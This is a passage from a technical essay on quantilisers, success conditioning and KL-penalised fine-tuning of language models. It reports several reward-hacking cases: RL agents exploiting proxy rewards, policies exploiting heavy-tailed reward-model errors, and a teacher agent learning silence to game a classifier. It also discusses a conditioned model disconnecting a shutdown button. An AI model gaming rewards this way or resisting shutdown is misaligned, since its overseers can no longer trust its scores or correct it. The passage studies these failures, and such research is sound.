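Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated environments, each with a proxy reward that differed from the performance he wanted. He ranked recorded human episodes by proxy reward and trained networks to copy the actions in the top fraction $q$ of episodes. A network that copied them perfectly would choose action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $P(a \mid s, G)$, where $G$ means that the episode's proxy return is in the top fraction, so the study also tests a form of conditioning on success.

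| Environment | Proxy reward | Intended performance | Recorded episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car between two hills | Distance to the right at each step | Reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper, a simulated walking robot | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball, an Atari game | Game score | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

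For comparison, Carey trained imitators on all the recordings and reinforcement learning agents on the proxy reward. The reinforcement learning agents found the loopholes. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball so that it bounced indefinitely.

The quantilisers achieved better intended performance than the reinforcement learning agents in all three environments, but they did not consistently beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ substantially outperformed the imitator, but quantilisers with larger fractions did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers performed somewhat worse than the imitator. The experiments covered values of $q$ from 0.5 down to 0.01, with five training runs each. Their results are more mixed than the abstract's claim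 that quantilisation outperforms the baselines.

The results also don't follow the theory closely. Taylor's guarantee applies only in Video Pinball, because the hidden part of the reward there is never positive, yet quantilisation worked best in Hopper. Carey notes that his quantilisers learned from only a sample of human behaviour and could only approximate the ideal distribution. The samples were small, with about four episodes in the top 1% of the pinball recordings, compared with 38 for Hopper. The Hopper agent also carried out the average of the movements its networks predicted for each joint instead of sampling its actions, and an average of common movements can be one that the demonstrators rarely made. Its success is therefore weak evidence for the cap on rare actions, though all three environments support the broader claim that staying close to human behaviour prevents some specification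 gaming.

### The price of a useful guarantee

Prompting a language model is another way to condition a predictor. Carey remarked in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that models such as GPT-3 resemble quantilisers because they generate human-like text, but that their guarantees are very weak. In his account, $q$ is the probability that a human would have written the prompt. If that probability is one in a billion, the cap allows a harmful continuation to be up to a billion times as likely as it was in human text overall.

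A larger $q$ gives a stronger guarantee but less improvement over the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantiliser is more dangerous than its underlying generative model to the extent that it is more powerful. The simplest design it describes draws many outputs from the model and returns the best one, so selecting roughly the best thousandth takes about a thousand samples. It expresses doubt that this can compete with using a bigger model and training it for longer. A commenter replied that quantilisers are meant to be safer than agents not built on generative models, and that developers might avoid the repeated sampling by training a second model on the filtered outputs. A return-conditioned model already avoids it because it learns the conditioned probabilities during training. But as Marks noted, this requires training data with rewards, which most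 internet text lacks.

All of these guarantees also depend on the base distribution being safe, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Even if the base distribution is safe, the guarantee reduces performance. If strategy 1 in the trading example were harmless, a maximiser would safely earn 100, while a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ would earn 32.6. Reducing $q$ to 0.01 would weaken the guarantee tenfold and raise the profit to only 46.

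## Fine-tuning a language model on successes or on a penalised reward

The formula for conditioning on success also applies to language models. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and success might mean a correct answer or a good rating from a human reader. Developers commonly fine-tune such a model (train it further towards a particular goal) in one of two ways. In success conditioning, the model writes many answers and the developer trains it to imitate the successful ones. In penalised reinforcement learning, training raises the average score of the model's answers minus a penalty for departing from the base model (the model before fine-tuning).

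Both methods start from the base model's answer probabilities. Conditioning on success can multiply a rare answer's probability by at most one over the base model's overall success rate, but reinforcement learning with a weak penalty can take an answer that the base model gives once in a thousand attempts and make it the usual answer, even if it scores only slightly better than the alternatives.

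Leading models are trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so pure conditioning does not describe them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) described all cutting-edge language models of the time as reinforcement learning agents with a penalty of this kind. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most systems trained on human ratings still used one as of 2026. Russo considers imitating successful answers a core part of the same training pipelines, and notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 used it to stabilise reinforcement learning.

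When a language model adds a token to a text, the only randomness is in which token it chooses. Conditioning every token on success therefore gives the same result as conditioning whole answers, by the cancellation in the previous section. For this reason, the examples below treat a whole answer as one action.

### What success conditioning maximises

Russo proved that exact success conditioning solves a trust-region problem, which means finding the best policy within a limited distance of the current one. The distance is the chi-squared divergence. For a new policy $\pi$ and a behaviour distribution $\beta$ in one situation, it is

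$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \beta(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right)^2$$

The fraction inside the brackets is the lift. The divergence is zero if every lift is 1, and it grows with the square of each lift's distance from 1.

The developer does not choose the limit on this distance. It equals a quantity that Russo calls action-influence, which measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. Write $p_a$ for the success rate after action $a$ and $\bar p$ for the overall success rate. Then

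$$I = \sum_a \beta(a)\left(\frac{p_a}{\bar p} - 1\right)^2$$

Action-influence is zero if all the actions succeed equally often, or if the model always takes the same action.

For a single situation the proof takes a few lines. The relative improvement from switching to $\pi$ for one action is

$$\frac{\sum_a \pi(a)\,p_a}{\bar p} - 1 = \sum_a \beta(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right)\left(\frac{p_a}{\bar p} - 1\right)$$

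By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2 \times I}$. If $\chi^2$ is constrained to be at most $I$, the improvement is also at most $I$. A policy reaches that maximum when each action's lift equals $p_a / \bar p$, the formula for conditioning on success. Russo's full theorem covers many situations together and weights each one by how often it occurs in successful episodes.

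The proof also shows that the relative improvement, the chi-squared divergence and the action-influence are equal in every situation. In the first section's three-action example, conditioning raised the success rate from 0.312 to 0.366, an improvement of 17.3%, and the other two quantities are both 0.173. The quantiliser in the previous section reached 0.432 from the same starting point, but its chi-squared divergence was 0.99, far above the limit.

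In Russo's example, two slot machines succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The recorded player chose each machine half the time and succeeded in half of all attempts. Among the successes, 49.5% came from the first machine and 50.5% from the second, so a player conditioned on success chooses them in those proportions. This raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always playing the better machine would give 0.505, so conditioning closes 1% of the gap. The action-influence and the relative improvement are both 0.0001.

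Neither machine is rare in the recordings. Conditioning on success barely changes how often the model chooses each one because their success rates are so close, even though enough recordings would show clearly which is better.

Russo describes this as a cautious failure. Exact conditioning never lowers the success rate, and when it improves it little, the policy hardly changes. A developer can check for this by comparing the fine-tuned model's token probabilities with the base model's on successful answers already collected, without generating or rating new ones. If success means passing a flawed test, the guarantee covers only the rate of passing that test.

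For text generation, Russo shows that a trained model's success rate differs from the exact policy's by at most $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the excess prediction error on successful answers. An excess of 0.02 allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. His proof gives the same bound for the probability of any event, including a rare answer, but the bound is loose for rare answers. Guaranteeing that a rare answer's probability is within 0.1 percentage points of the exact value would require $\Delta$ to be at most 0.000002.

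### How far a rare action can rise

The chi-squared divergence penalises making a rare action likely much more than dropping an action. Dropping an action adds only its old probability to the sum, whereas making a one-in-1,000 action certain gives a total divergence of 999.

Penalised reinforcement learning usually measures distance by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence instead:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

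Making a one-in-1,000 action certain produces a KL divergence of $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats. For a one-in-a-million action, the KL divergence only doubles, to 13.8 nats, while the chi-squared divergence becomes about a thousand times larger.

Russo's lemma on rare actions describes the difference in the limit. Suppose the behaviour distribution gives an action probability $d$ and spreads the rest evenly over the other actions. As $d$ approaches zero, the action's probability can rise to the order of $\sqrt d$ under a fixed chi-squared budget and to the order of $1/\log(1/d)$ under a fixed KL budget. The table gives exact values for a budget of 0.1 under each measure. The last column gives the highest probability that exact conditioning can reach, which is $d$ divided by the overall success rate, or $2d$ when half of all answers succeed.

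| Probability in the data | Highest with a chi-squared budget of 0.1 | Highest with a KL budget of 0.1 | Ceiling for exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.1% | 8.1% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| 1 in a million | 0.032% | 1.2% | 0.0002% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 0.68% | 0.0000002% |

Between the second row and the last, the action becomes a million times rarer, while the chi-squared maximum falls about a thousandfold and the KL maximum only about fivefold.

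The ceiling for exact conditioning falls by the full factor of a million, so conditioning is stricter than the lemma alone implies. The lemma assumes a fixed chi-squared budget, and an agent could use all of it on the rare action. In conditioning, the budget is the action-influence, to which a rare action can contribute little. With an overall success rate of one half, an action's lift is at most 2, so the rare action adds at most $d$ to the action-influence.

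### The optimum under a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training usually applies this score at the end of the answer and spreads the KL penalty across the tokens.

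Let $r(y)$ be the reward for answer $y$, $\beta(y)$ its probability under the base model, and $\lambda$ the penalty weight, which sets how much reward one nat of KL divergence costs. Training tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \lambda \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\beta(y)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

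$$r(y) - \lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\beta(y)} + 1\right) + \mu = 0$$

Solving for $\log \pi(y)$ gives $\log \beta(y) + r(y)/\lambda$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Exponentiating then gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\beta(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $Z$ rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This is the exponential weighting that made Marks nervous, and an appendix to *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* makes the same connection to KL penalties.

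An answer with zero probability stays at zero, as it does under conditioning. But the relative probability of two answers depends on the difference between their rewards, divided by the penalty weight. Under conditioning, it depends on the ratio of their success rates, which is close to 1 when both rates are high and similar.

Suppose the base model gives one answer 0.1% of the time. That answer has a reward of 1.0, and every other answer has a reward of 0.9. To condition on success, we treat each answer's reward as its probability of success.

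| Method | Probability of the rare answer |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10% |
| Conditioning on success | 0.11% |
| KL penalty, weight 1 | 0.11% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.27% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.02 | 13% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.01 | 96% |
| No penalty | 100% |

The jump near the bottom occurs because making the rare answer certain requires a divergence of 6.9 nats, which is multiplied by the weight to give the penalty. At a weight of 0.1 the penalty is 0.69, far more than the 0.1 of reward to be gained, but at 0.01 it is only 0.069, less than the gain. The rare answer becomes more likely than all the others combined once the weight falls below about 0.0145. Halving the weight can therefore have almost no effect at one setting and change the model's behaviour completely at another.

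A chi-squared penalty with the same weight of 0.01 would raise the rare answer's probability to only 0.6%. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes chi-squared regularisation to stop language models from exploiting errors in their reward models. It argues that the chi-squared divergence, unlike the KL divergence, measures how far a reward model's accuracy on the base model's answers carries over to the new model's answers. Few of the base model's answers resemble a rare one, so the reward model has had few examples from which to learn how to score it.

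### Penalties as Bayesian evidence

Conditioning on success and maximising a penalised reward are both Bayesian updates. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the base model as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ as the evidence. The penalised objective equals a constant minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the trained model to the resulting posterior, so maximising it brings the model as close as possible to that posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's complete episodes.

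Korbak and colleagues make the connection to conditioning exact in an appendix. If the reward is the logarithm of an answer's success probability and the penalty weight is 1, then $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ is the success probability, and the penalised optimum is the base model conditioned on success. With a weight of $1/n$, $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ is the success probability raised to the power $n$, which is the chance of passing $n$ independent tests. A weight of 0.01 therefore amounts to conditioning on a hundred successes in a row. In the example above, an answer with a success rate of 0.9 passes a hundred tests about once in 38,000 attempts, while the rare answer always passes. Conditioning on a hundred successes would give the rare answer a probability of 97%.

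*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the penalty weight as setting the size of the update, with a strong penalty producing a modest update. A Bayesian update can still make rare answers common. One success is weak evidence when most answers succeed, but the developer can make the evidence as strong as they like by lowering the penalty weight.

Korbak and colleagues use the equivalence to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Without a penalty, the optimal language model produces only the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, a problem they call distribution collapse. Adding a penalty preserves some of the base model's variety at the optimum. Other methods that minimise a divergence also work, and they are not reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not explain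 some experimental regularities, such as reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

Later work questions whether the penalty preserves variety in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected return creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it, and only when carefully tuned. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that the usual KL penalty discourages answers that were unlikely under the base model but does not discourage dropping valid ones. A model can therefore settle on a few shortcuts with little penalty if the base model already used them. Both findings are consistent with the equivalence, because the posterior itself becomes narrow when the penalty weight is small.

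### The best of a hundred answers

Best-of-$n$ sampling, the simplest quantiliser design from the previous section, needs no further training: a reward model picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. A rare answer can win only if it appears among the $n$. In the example above, the chance that the 0.1% answer appears at least once in 100 samples is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

Best-of-100 sampling cannot raise the answer's probability above this level, however high the answer scores. It cannot make any answer more than 100 times as likely as before. The developer would need about 3,100 samples per question to match the 96% that the KL penalty produced at a weight of 0.01.

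*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-$n$ sampling has a KL divergence of at most $\log n$ nats from the base model, and that it becomes equivalent to the KL-constrained optimum in a limit where $n$ grows exponentially. That equivalence can't be relied on for a single rare answer. A model allowed any change within a KL divergence of $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, could give the 0.1% answer about 75% of the time, but best-of-100 sampling in the example diverges from the base model by only about 0.34 nats.

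### When the reward model makes large errors

The penalty is meant to keep the model near answers that the reward model can score accurately. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail even when the KL divergence is close to zero. They write the reward model's score as the answer's true value plus an error, and their result depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

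Suppose the base model produces an answer with an error of size $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, which is heavy-tailed. A policy that produces such answers with probability $10/t$ gains about 10 points on average from errors alone. The table compares its KL divergence from the base model with the divergence in a light-tailed case, where the base probability is $e^{-t}$.

| Size of the error | Probability under the new policy | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
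|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same score for a smaller and smaller penalty by exploiting rarer and larger errors. It behaves like the base model almost all the time, so its answers are hardly any better, but its average score can be arbitrarily high. With the light tail, large errors are so rare that their size gives the policy no advantage.

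A limit on chi-squared divergence would stop this policy, whose divergence is about 100,000 in the first row and 100 million in the last. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again, any such limit bounds the gain in average score whenever the score has finite variance under the base model. If the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, that protection disappears too.

Conditioning has a related weakness. Kwa and colleagues consider a developer who keeps only answers that score above a threshold and raises that threshold without limit. If the errors in the score are independent of true value and have heavy enough tails, the average true value of the remaining answers falls back to the base model's average, because almost all of them passed through a large error. If the errors are independent and have light enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without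 limit. In both cases the success rate approaches zero, so the ceiling on lift disappears. At a fixed success rate, the ceiling remains however large the errors are.

Kwa and colleagues then tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, and used the larger, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed except for Starling's on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. Producing the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03, so it was not a way to get a high average score with little divergence. They did not search every possible sequence, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

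The results do not show that the penalty explains why training on human feedback works. The favourable theorems assume that a reward model's errors are independent of an answer's true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also reports that explicit KL penalties raised the reward model's score, but not the true reward, at the same distance from the base model.

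*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model trained to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers. The KL penalty greatly improved policies trained with an ordinary reward model, but policies trained with the pessimistic one did better without the penalty and performed well despite moving far from the base model. This suggests that moving far from the base model is harmful mainly when the reward model misjudges the answers the policy then gives.

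### When the base model only imitates a trusted policy

All the limits so far measure distance from the base model, but developers usually trust the people whose behaviour the model learned from, and the model only approximates that behaviour. If people never take some action but the model gives it a small probability, a policy that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the model and an infinite one from the people. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will seek out such actions.

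Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable rule that might explain the demonstrators' behaviour and gives more weight to rules with shorter programs. One rule is "act like the demonstrators". Another is "act like the demonstrators until a particular new event happens, then maximise reward". The two rules make identical predictions until the event occurs, so earlier data can't distinguish them. If the extra clause adds 100 bits to the program, the second rule has $2^{-100}$ times the weight of the first, or less than one part in $10^{30}$.

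Following the second rule with certainty then adds only about 69 nats of KL divergence. Spread over a million tokens, this is too small to notice at any one token. Conditioning on an event that one answer in a thousand satisfies could make the rule at most a thousand times as likely, leaving its probability below one in $10^{27}$. Collecting more demonstrations makes the KL limit only slightly more effective, because Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly.

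Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base version of Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A classifier rated how positive each reply was, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. A fixed penalty per token had worked badly because the agent either ignored it after finding a rewarding strategy or never learned one. The researchers therefore gave each agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

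The agents learned to say nothing. A silent teacher tended to produce a silent student, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it at the start to establish silence, which the base model itself then predicted would continue. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. In 89% of comparisons, GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's conversations to those of the 20-nat agent. Longer conversations with the same total budget contained silence at least as often, although the KL divergence per token was lower.

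A budget of 10 nats is enough for the agent to always do something that the base model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent probably moved further from human behaviour than from the base model. The experiment does not confirm the whole theorem, because silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

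Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible rule assigns to it. If the demonstrators never take an action and the correct rule is among the plausible ones, the action's probability is zero, and no finite KL budget can raise it. When the plausible rules disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale, so they could not test it. They also acknowledge that ruling out behaviour no human would show could limit a superhuman system, since some of its most useful actions may be ones that no demonstrator ever took.

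## Gambling machines: when a high return comes from luck

If every episode either succeeds or fails, conditioning on success can be slow to favour the better action, but Russo's trust-region theorem guarantees that it never lowers the success rate. In many environments, however, returns take a range of values, and the action most often followed by a very high return may have a poor average. Conditioning on that return makes the worse action more likely. This problem is separate from rarity, because it can suppress a good action even if nearly every recorded player took it.

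### A sure point or a small chance of ten

Suppose a player makes a single choice. One action always gives 1 point. The other is a gamble that gives 10 points with probability 1% and nothing otherwise, so it averages 0.1 points. Only 0.1% of recorded players gambled.

In a million recorded games, about 1,000 players gambled and about 10 of them won. Only those winners scored 10, so an exact predictor gambles every time the user asks for a return of 10. Its average return is then 0.1, while the recorded players averaged almost 1.

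The gamble's rarity does not stop a model asked for 10 points from choosing it. The sure action never produces 10 points, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the gamble has no upper limit and outweighs the odds of 999 to 1 against it. The locked door in the shutdown game worked in the same way, but a player can expect to benefit from opening the door. Here, copying the ten winners' choice does not reproduce their luck. A request for exactly 0 points would also make the model gamble every time, since only gamblers scored 0.

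*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives almost the same example, with a choice between a certain 10 points and a 1% chance of 100. It calls a conditioned model inconsistent if its average return differs from the return the user requested. In the example, the user requests 100 and gets 1 on average.

### A target that is slightly too high

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that conditioning on a high return can eliminate a good action even if it was common in the data. In their example, half of the recorded players take an action that always gives a reward of $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.01. The other half take a gamble that gives 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. If the user asks for a return of 1, the probability of the good action falls from one half to zero, because that action never gives exactly 1. With $\epsilon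 = 0.01$, the average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.01.

The request was only 0.01 too high. A request for 0.99 would have given the good action a probability of 1, but the user would have had to know in advance to request 0.99.

In another of their examples, no choice of target solves the problem. The good action succeeds with probability $1-\epsilon$, but the recorded players took it with probability only $\epsilon$. The other action succeeds with probability $\epsilon$. Success gives a reward of 1 and failure gives 0. The probability of the good action after conditioning on a return of 1 is

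$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon(1-\epsilon) + (1-\epsilon)\epsilon} = \frac{1}{2}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the good action succeeds 99 times as often as the other action, but the recorded players took it 1/99 as often, so the two factors cancel. Conditioning on a return of 1 raises the good action's probability from 1% to 50% and the average reward from about 0.02 to 0.5. Always taking the good action would earn an average of 0.99. Conditioning on 0, the only other possible return, would reduce the good action's probability to about 0.01%.

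Luck matters in this example too: without the common action's occasional successes, conditioning would make the good action certain.

### When the model earns what the user asks for

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' Theorem 1 limits how far the average return can fall short of the target. It applies to an exact predictor in an environment with $H$ steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It makes three assumptions:

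- Return coverage: from every starting situation, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of recorded episodes earned exactly the target return.
- Near-determinism: for every situation and action there is a usual reward and a usual next situation, and the probability that either one turns out differently is at most $\epsilon$. The starting situation can be as random as the environment likes.
- Consistent targets: after each step, the target falls by exactly the reward received, as it does in a decision transformer.

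If $f(s_1)$ is the target in the starting situation and $J$ is the average return that the conditioned model earns, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

The term $\epsilon/\alpha$ is the frequency of flukes divided by the frequency of the target. If flukes are about as common as episodes that reached the target, most of those episodes may have been flukes. One factor of $H$ appears because a chance event can occur at every step, and the other because one such event can reduce the return by up to $H$ points.

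We can apply the theorem to the choice between 1 sure point and a chance of 10 by dividing all the points by 10 so that they lie between 0 and 1. Here $H = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. For the target of 10 points, $\alpha$ is 0.00001 and the bound is about 1,000, which is useless because the shortfall can't exceed 1. For the target of 1 point, $\alpha$ is 0.999 and the bound is 0.03, or 0.3 points on the original scale, while the actual shortfall is zero.

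If nothing after the start is random, $\epsilon$ and the bound are both zero. The model then earns whatever return the user asks for, provided some fraction of recorded episodes earned it, so it is optimal if the user asks for the highest achievable return. This holds however rare those episodes are, but it doesn't establish how many recordings a real network needs.

Even a little randomness can break the guarantee. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two examples that are within $\epsilon$ of deterministic, and in both the conditioned model does far worse than the best policy, no matter how small $\epsilon$ is.

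### Raising the threshold

A user who doesn't know the right target might ask for any return above a threshold. Russo shows that raising the threshold can help up to a point and then do harm. His example has 100 slot machines, or "arms", whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. One special arm averages 0.9, and most of its rewards are close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, with most of their rewards near 0 or near 1. The recorded players chose all the arms equally often.

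Russo gives the 99 ordinary arms slightly different reward distributions. The table simplifies his example by using Beta(0.5, 0.5) for all of them, and keeps his Beta(18, 2) for the special arm. The "proportional" row uses what Russo calls a faithful reduction, in which an episode with a return of 0.7, for example, counts as a success with probability 0.7. The success rate then equals the expected reward, so conditioning on success cannot lower it.

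| Definition of success | Success rate, special arm | Success rate, ordinary arm | Probability of special arm after conditioning | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Proportional to reward | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 2.0% | 0.508 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.95 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% | 0.507 |
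| Reward above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.24% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 works well because the special arm nearly always exceeds it and the ordinary arms usually don't. When the threshold is above about 0.97, the ordinary arms exceed it more often than the special arm does, and conditioning does worse than copying the recorded players.

Russo gives an exact formula for this trade-off. In any one situation, the improvement from conditioning on a substitute for the faithful success event, divided by the improvement from the faithful event, is

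$$\sqrt{\frac{\tilde I}{I}} \times \text{correlation}$$

Here $I$ is the action-influence under the faithful event, and $\tilde I$ is the same quantity under the substitute. The correlation is between the actions' success rates under the two events, with each action weighted by how often the recorded players took it. A threshold that separates the actions more sharply increases the first factor, but one that favors volatile actions reduces the correlation and can make it negative. When the correlation is negative, conditioning lowers the average reward.

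In the simplified version, even the best threshold gives the special arm only about a 3.1% chance of being chosen, because its success rate at that threshold is about three times that of an ordinary arm and there are 99 ordinary arms. A well-chosen threshold removes the distortion caused by luck, but most of the suppression caused by the special arm's rarity remains.

### Slot machines, 2048 and Connect Four

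*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tests return conditioning in three random environments. In the simplest, the agent can play one of two slot machines or take an action that guarantees 1 point. One of the machines can also pay 1 point, but it loses on average. When conditioned on a return of 1, the agent sometimes played that machine and averaged −0.17.

The formula gives the same figure for a machine that pays 1 or loses 6 with equal probability, if the recorded players chose the three actions equally often and the other machine never paid exactly 1. The sure action always gives the requested return of 1 and the machine gives it half the time, so the agent plays the machine a third of the time. The machine averages −2.5, so the agent's expected reward is one third of −2.5 plus two thirds of 1, or about −0.17. The losses of 6 don't affect the agent's choice because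 no episode with a return of 1 contains them.

The other two environments are games with many moves. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles together on a grid while new tiles appear at random. The player wins this version by making a 128 tile. According to Paster and colleagues, the return-conditioned agent couldn't distinguish recorded games won through good play from those won through luck.

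In Connect Four, two players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. The agent's opponent usually played optimally but on rare occasions would not play in the rightmost column. A plan that depends on this mistake wins only when the opponent makes it. The mistake therefore occurs in every recorded win with such a plan, so the return-conditioned agent sometimes played as if the opponent were certain to make it.

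It is unclear how much this reduced the agent's return. Paster and colleagues report an average return of 0.8 in their main results but at most 0.2 (equivalent to winning 60% of games) in the text. They report 0.24 for a simpler network in an appendix, so the two figures may come from different architectures.

The return-conditioned agent did not improve when the researchers trained it on more recordings. The formula implies this result, since even an exact predictor makes these mistakes.

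### Separating choices from luck

Paster and colleagues' alternative, ESPER, sorts recorded episodes into clusters, calculates each cluster's average return, and trains the model to predict actions from that average instead of the episode's own return. An adversarial training loss discourages clusters that reveal how chance events turned out. A cluster containing only the slot machine's wins would make gambling look like a certain win, so training pushes the wins and losses into the same cluster. That cluster has a negative average return, so a model asked for 1 point chooses the sure action.

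In tests, ESPER matched the requested return much more closely than ordinary return conditioning did, and it could achieve any possible return in the gambling environment. It learned clusters for winning and losing play in Connect Four, and for random and expert play in 2048. It also improved with more data.

Yang and colleagues object that ESPER does not allow for randomness in rewards, and that two very different ways of playing can have the same average return. A model conditioned on that average would mix them. Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, replaces the return with a learned summary $z$ of what happens later in the episode. The summary can contain information about the player's future actions but not about the environment's chance events:

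$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0 \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0$$

MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. The history $h_t$ includes the current situation, $r_t$ is the next reward and $s_{t+1}$ is the next situation. In the choice between 1 sure point and a chance of 10, $z$ can record that the player gambled but not whether the player won. Training approximates these constraints with a penalty.

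To run the model, the program samples many values of $z$, estimates the average return for each and conditions on the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that this estimate equals the model's actual average return if the constraints hold, the recordings reflect the real environment and the networks make no errors.

Their experiments include a version of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' rare good action, in which 10% to 50% of recorded choices went to the better arm. Return conditioning did not favor either arm at any setting, as the formula predicts, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible reward. The researchers also replaced some recorded actions with random ones in FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a grid of ice and may slip sideways. The methods performed similarly when 30% of actions were random. At 70%, a decision transformer had little advantage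 over plain imitation, but Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable policies.

Removing luck in this way can also remove the effect of rarity. Suppose $z$ in the shutdown game records only whether the player disconnects the button, which 0.1% of recorded players did. If the program samples 1,000 values of $z$, "disconnects" has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. If it appears, and the return estimates are accurate enough to distinguish 1,000 points from 990, the program selects it and the model disconnects the button.

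A method can remove the influence of luck and still choose rare actions rarely. *A Tractable Inference Perspective of Offline RL* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) aims to sample from the recorded actions whose expected return is above a threshold, in their original proportions, which amounts to a quantiliser with a threshold. In the first section's example, a threshold of 0.4 would keep actions A and C and drop B, leaving C with a probability of 3.9%. The paper proves that exact conditioning on expected return is NP-hard even for a very simple model of actions and returns, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Its approximation, Trifle, uses return conditioning to propose actions and then rejects those with a low estimated average return.

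### Telling rarity from luck

We can tell which problem is at work by comparing the likelihood ratio in favour of the better of two actions with the odds against that action in the data. The better action is the one with the higher average return in the recordings.

If the ratio is below 1, the target favours the worse action because of luck. If the ratio is above 1 but below the odds, the target favours the better action, but the model still chooses it less often than the worse one because it is rare.

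| Better action and alternative | Likelihood ratio | Odds against the better action | Cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
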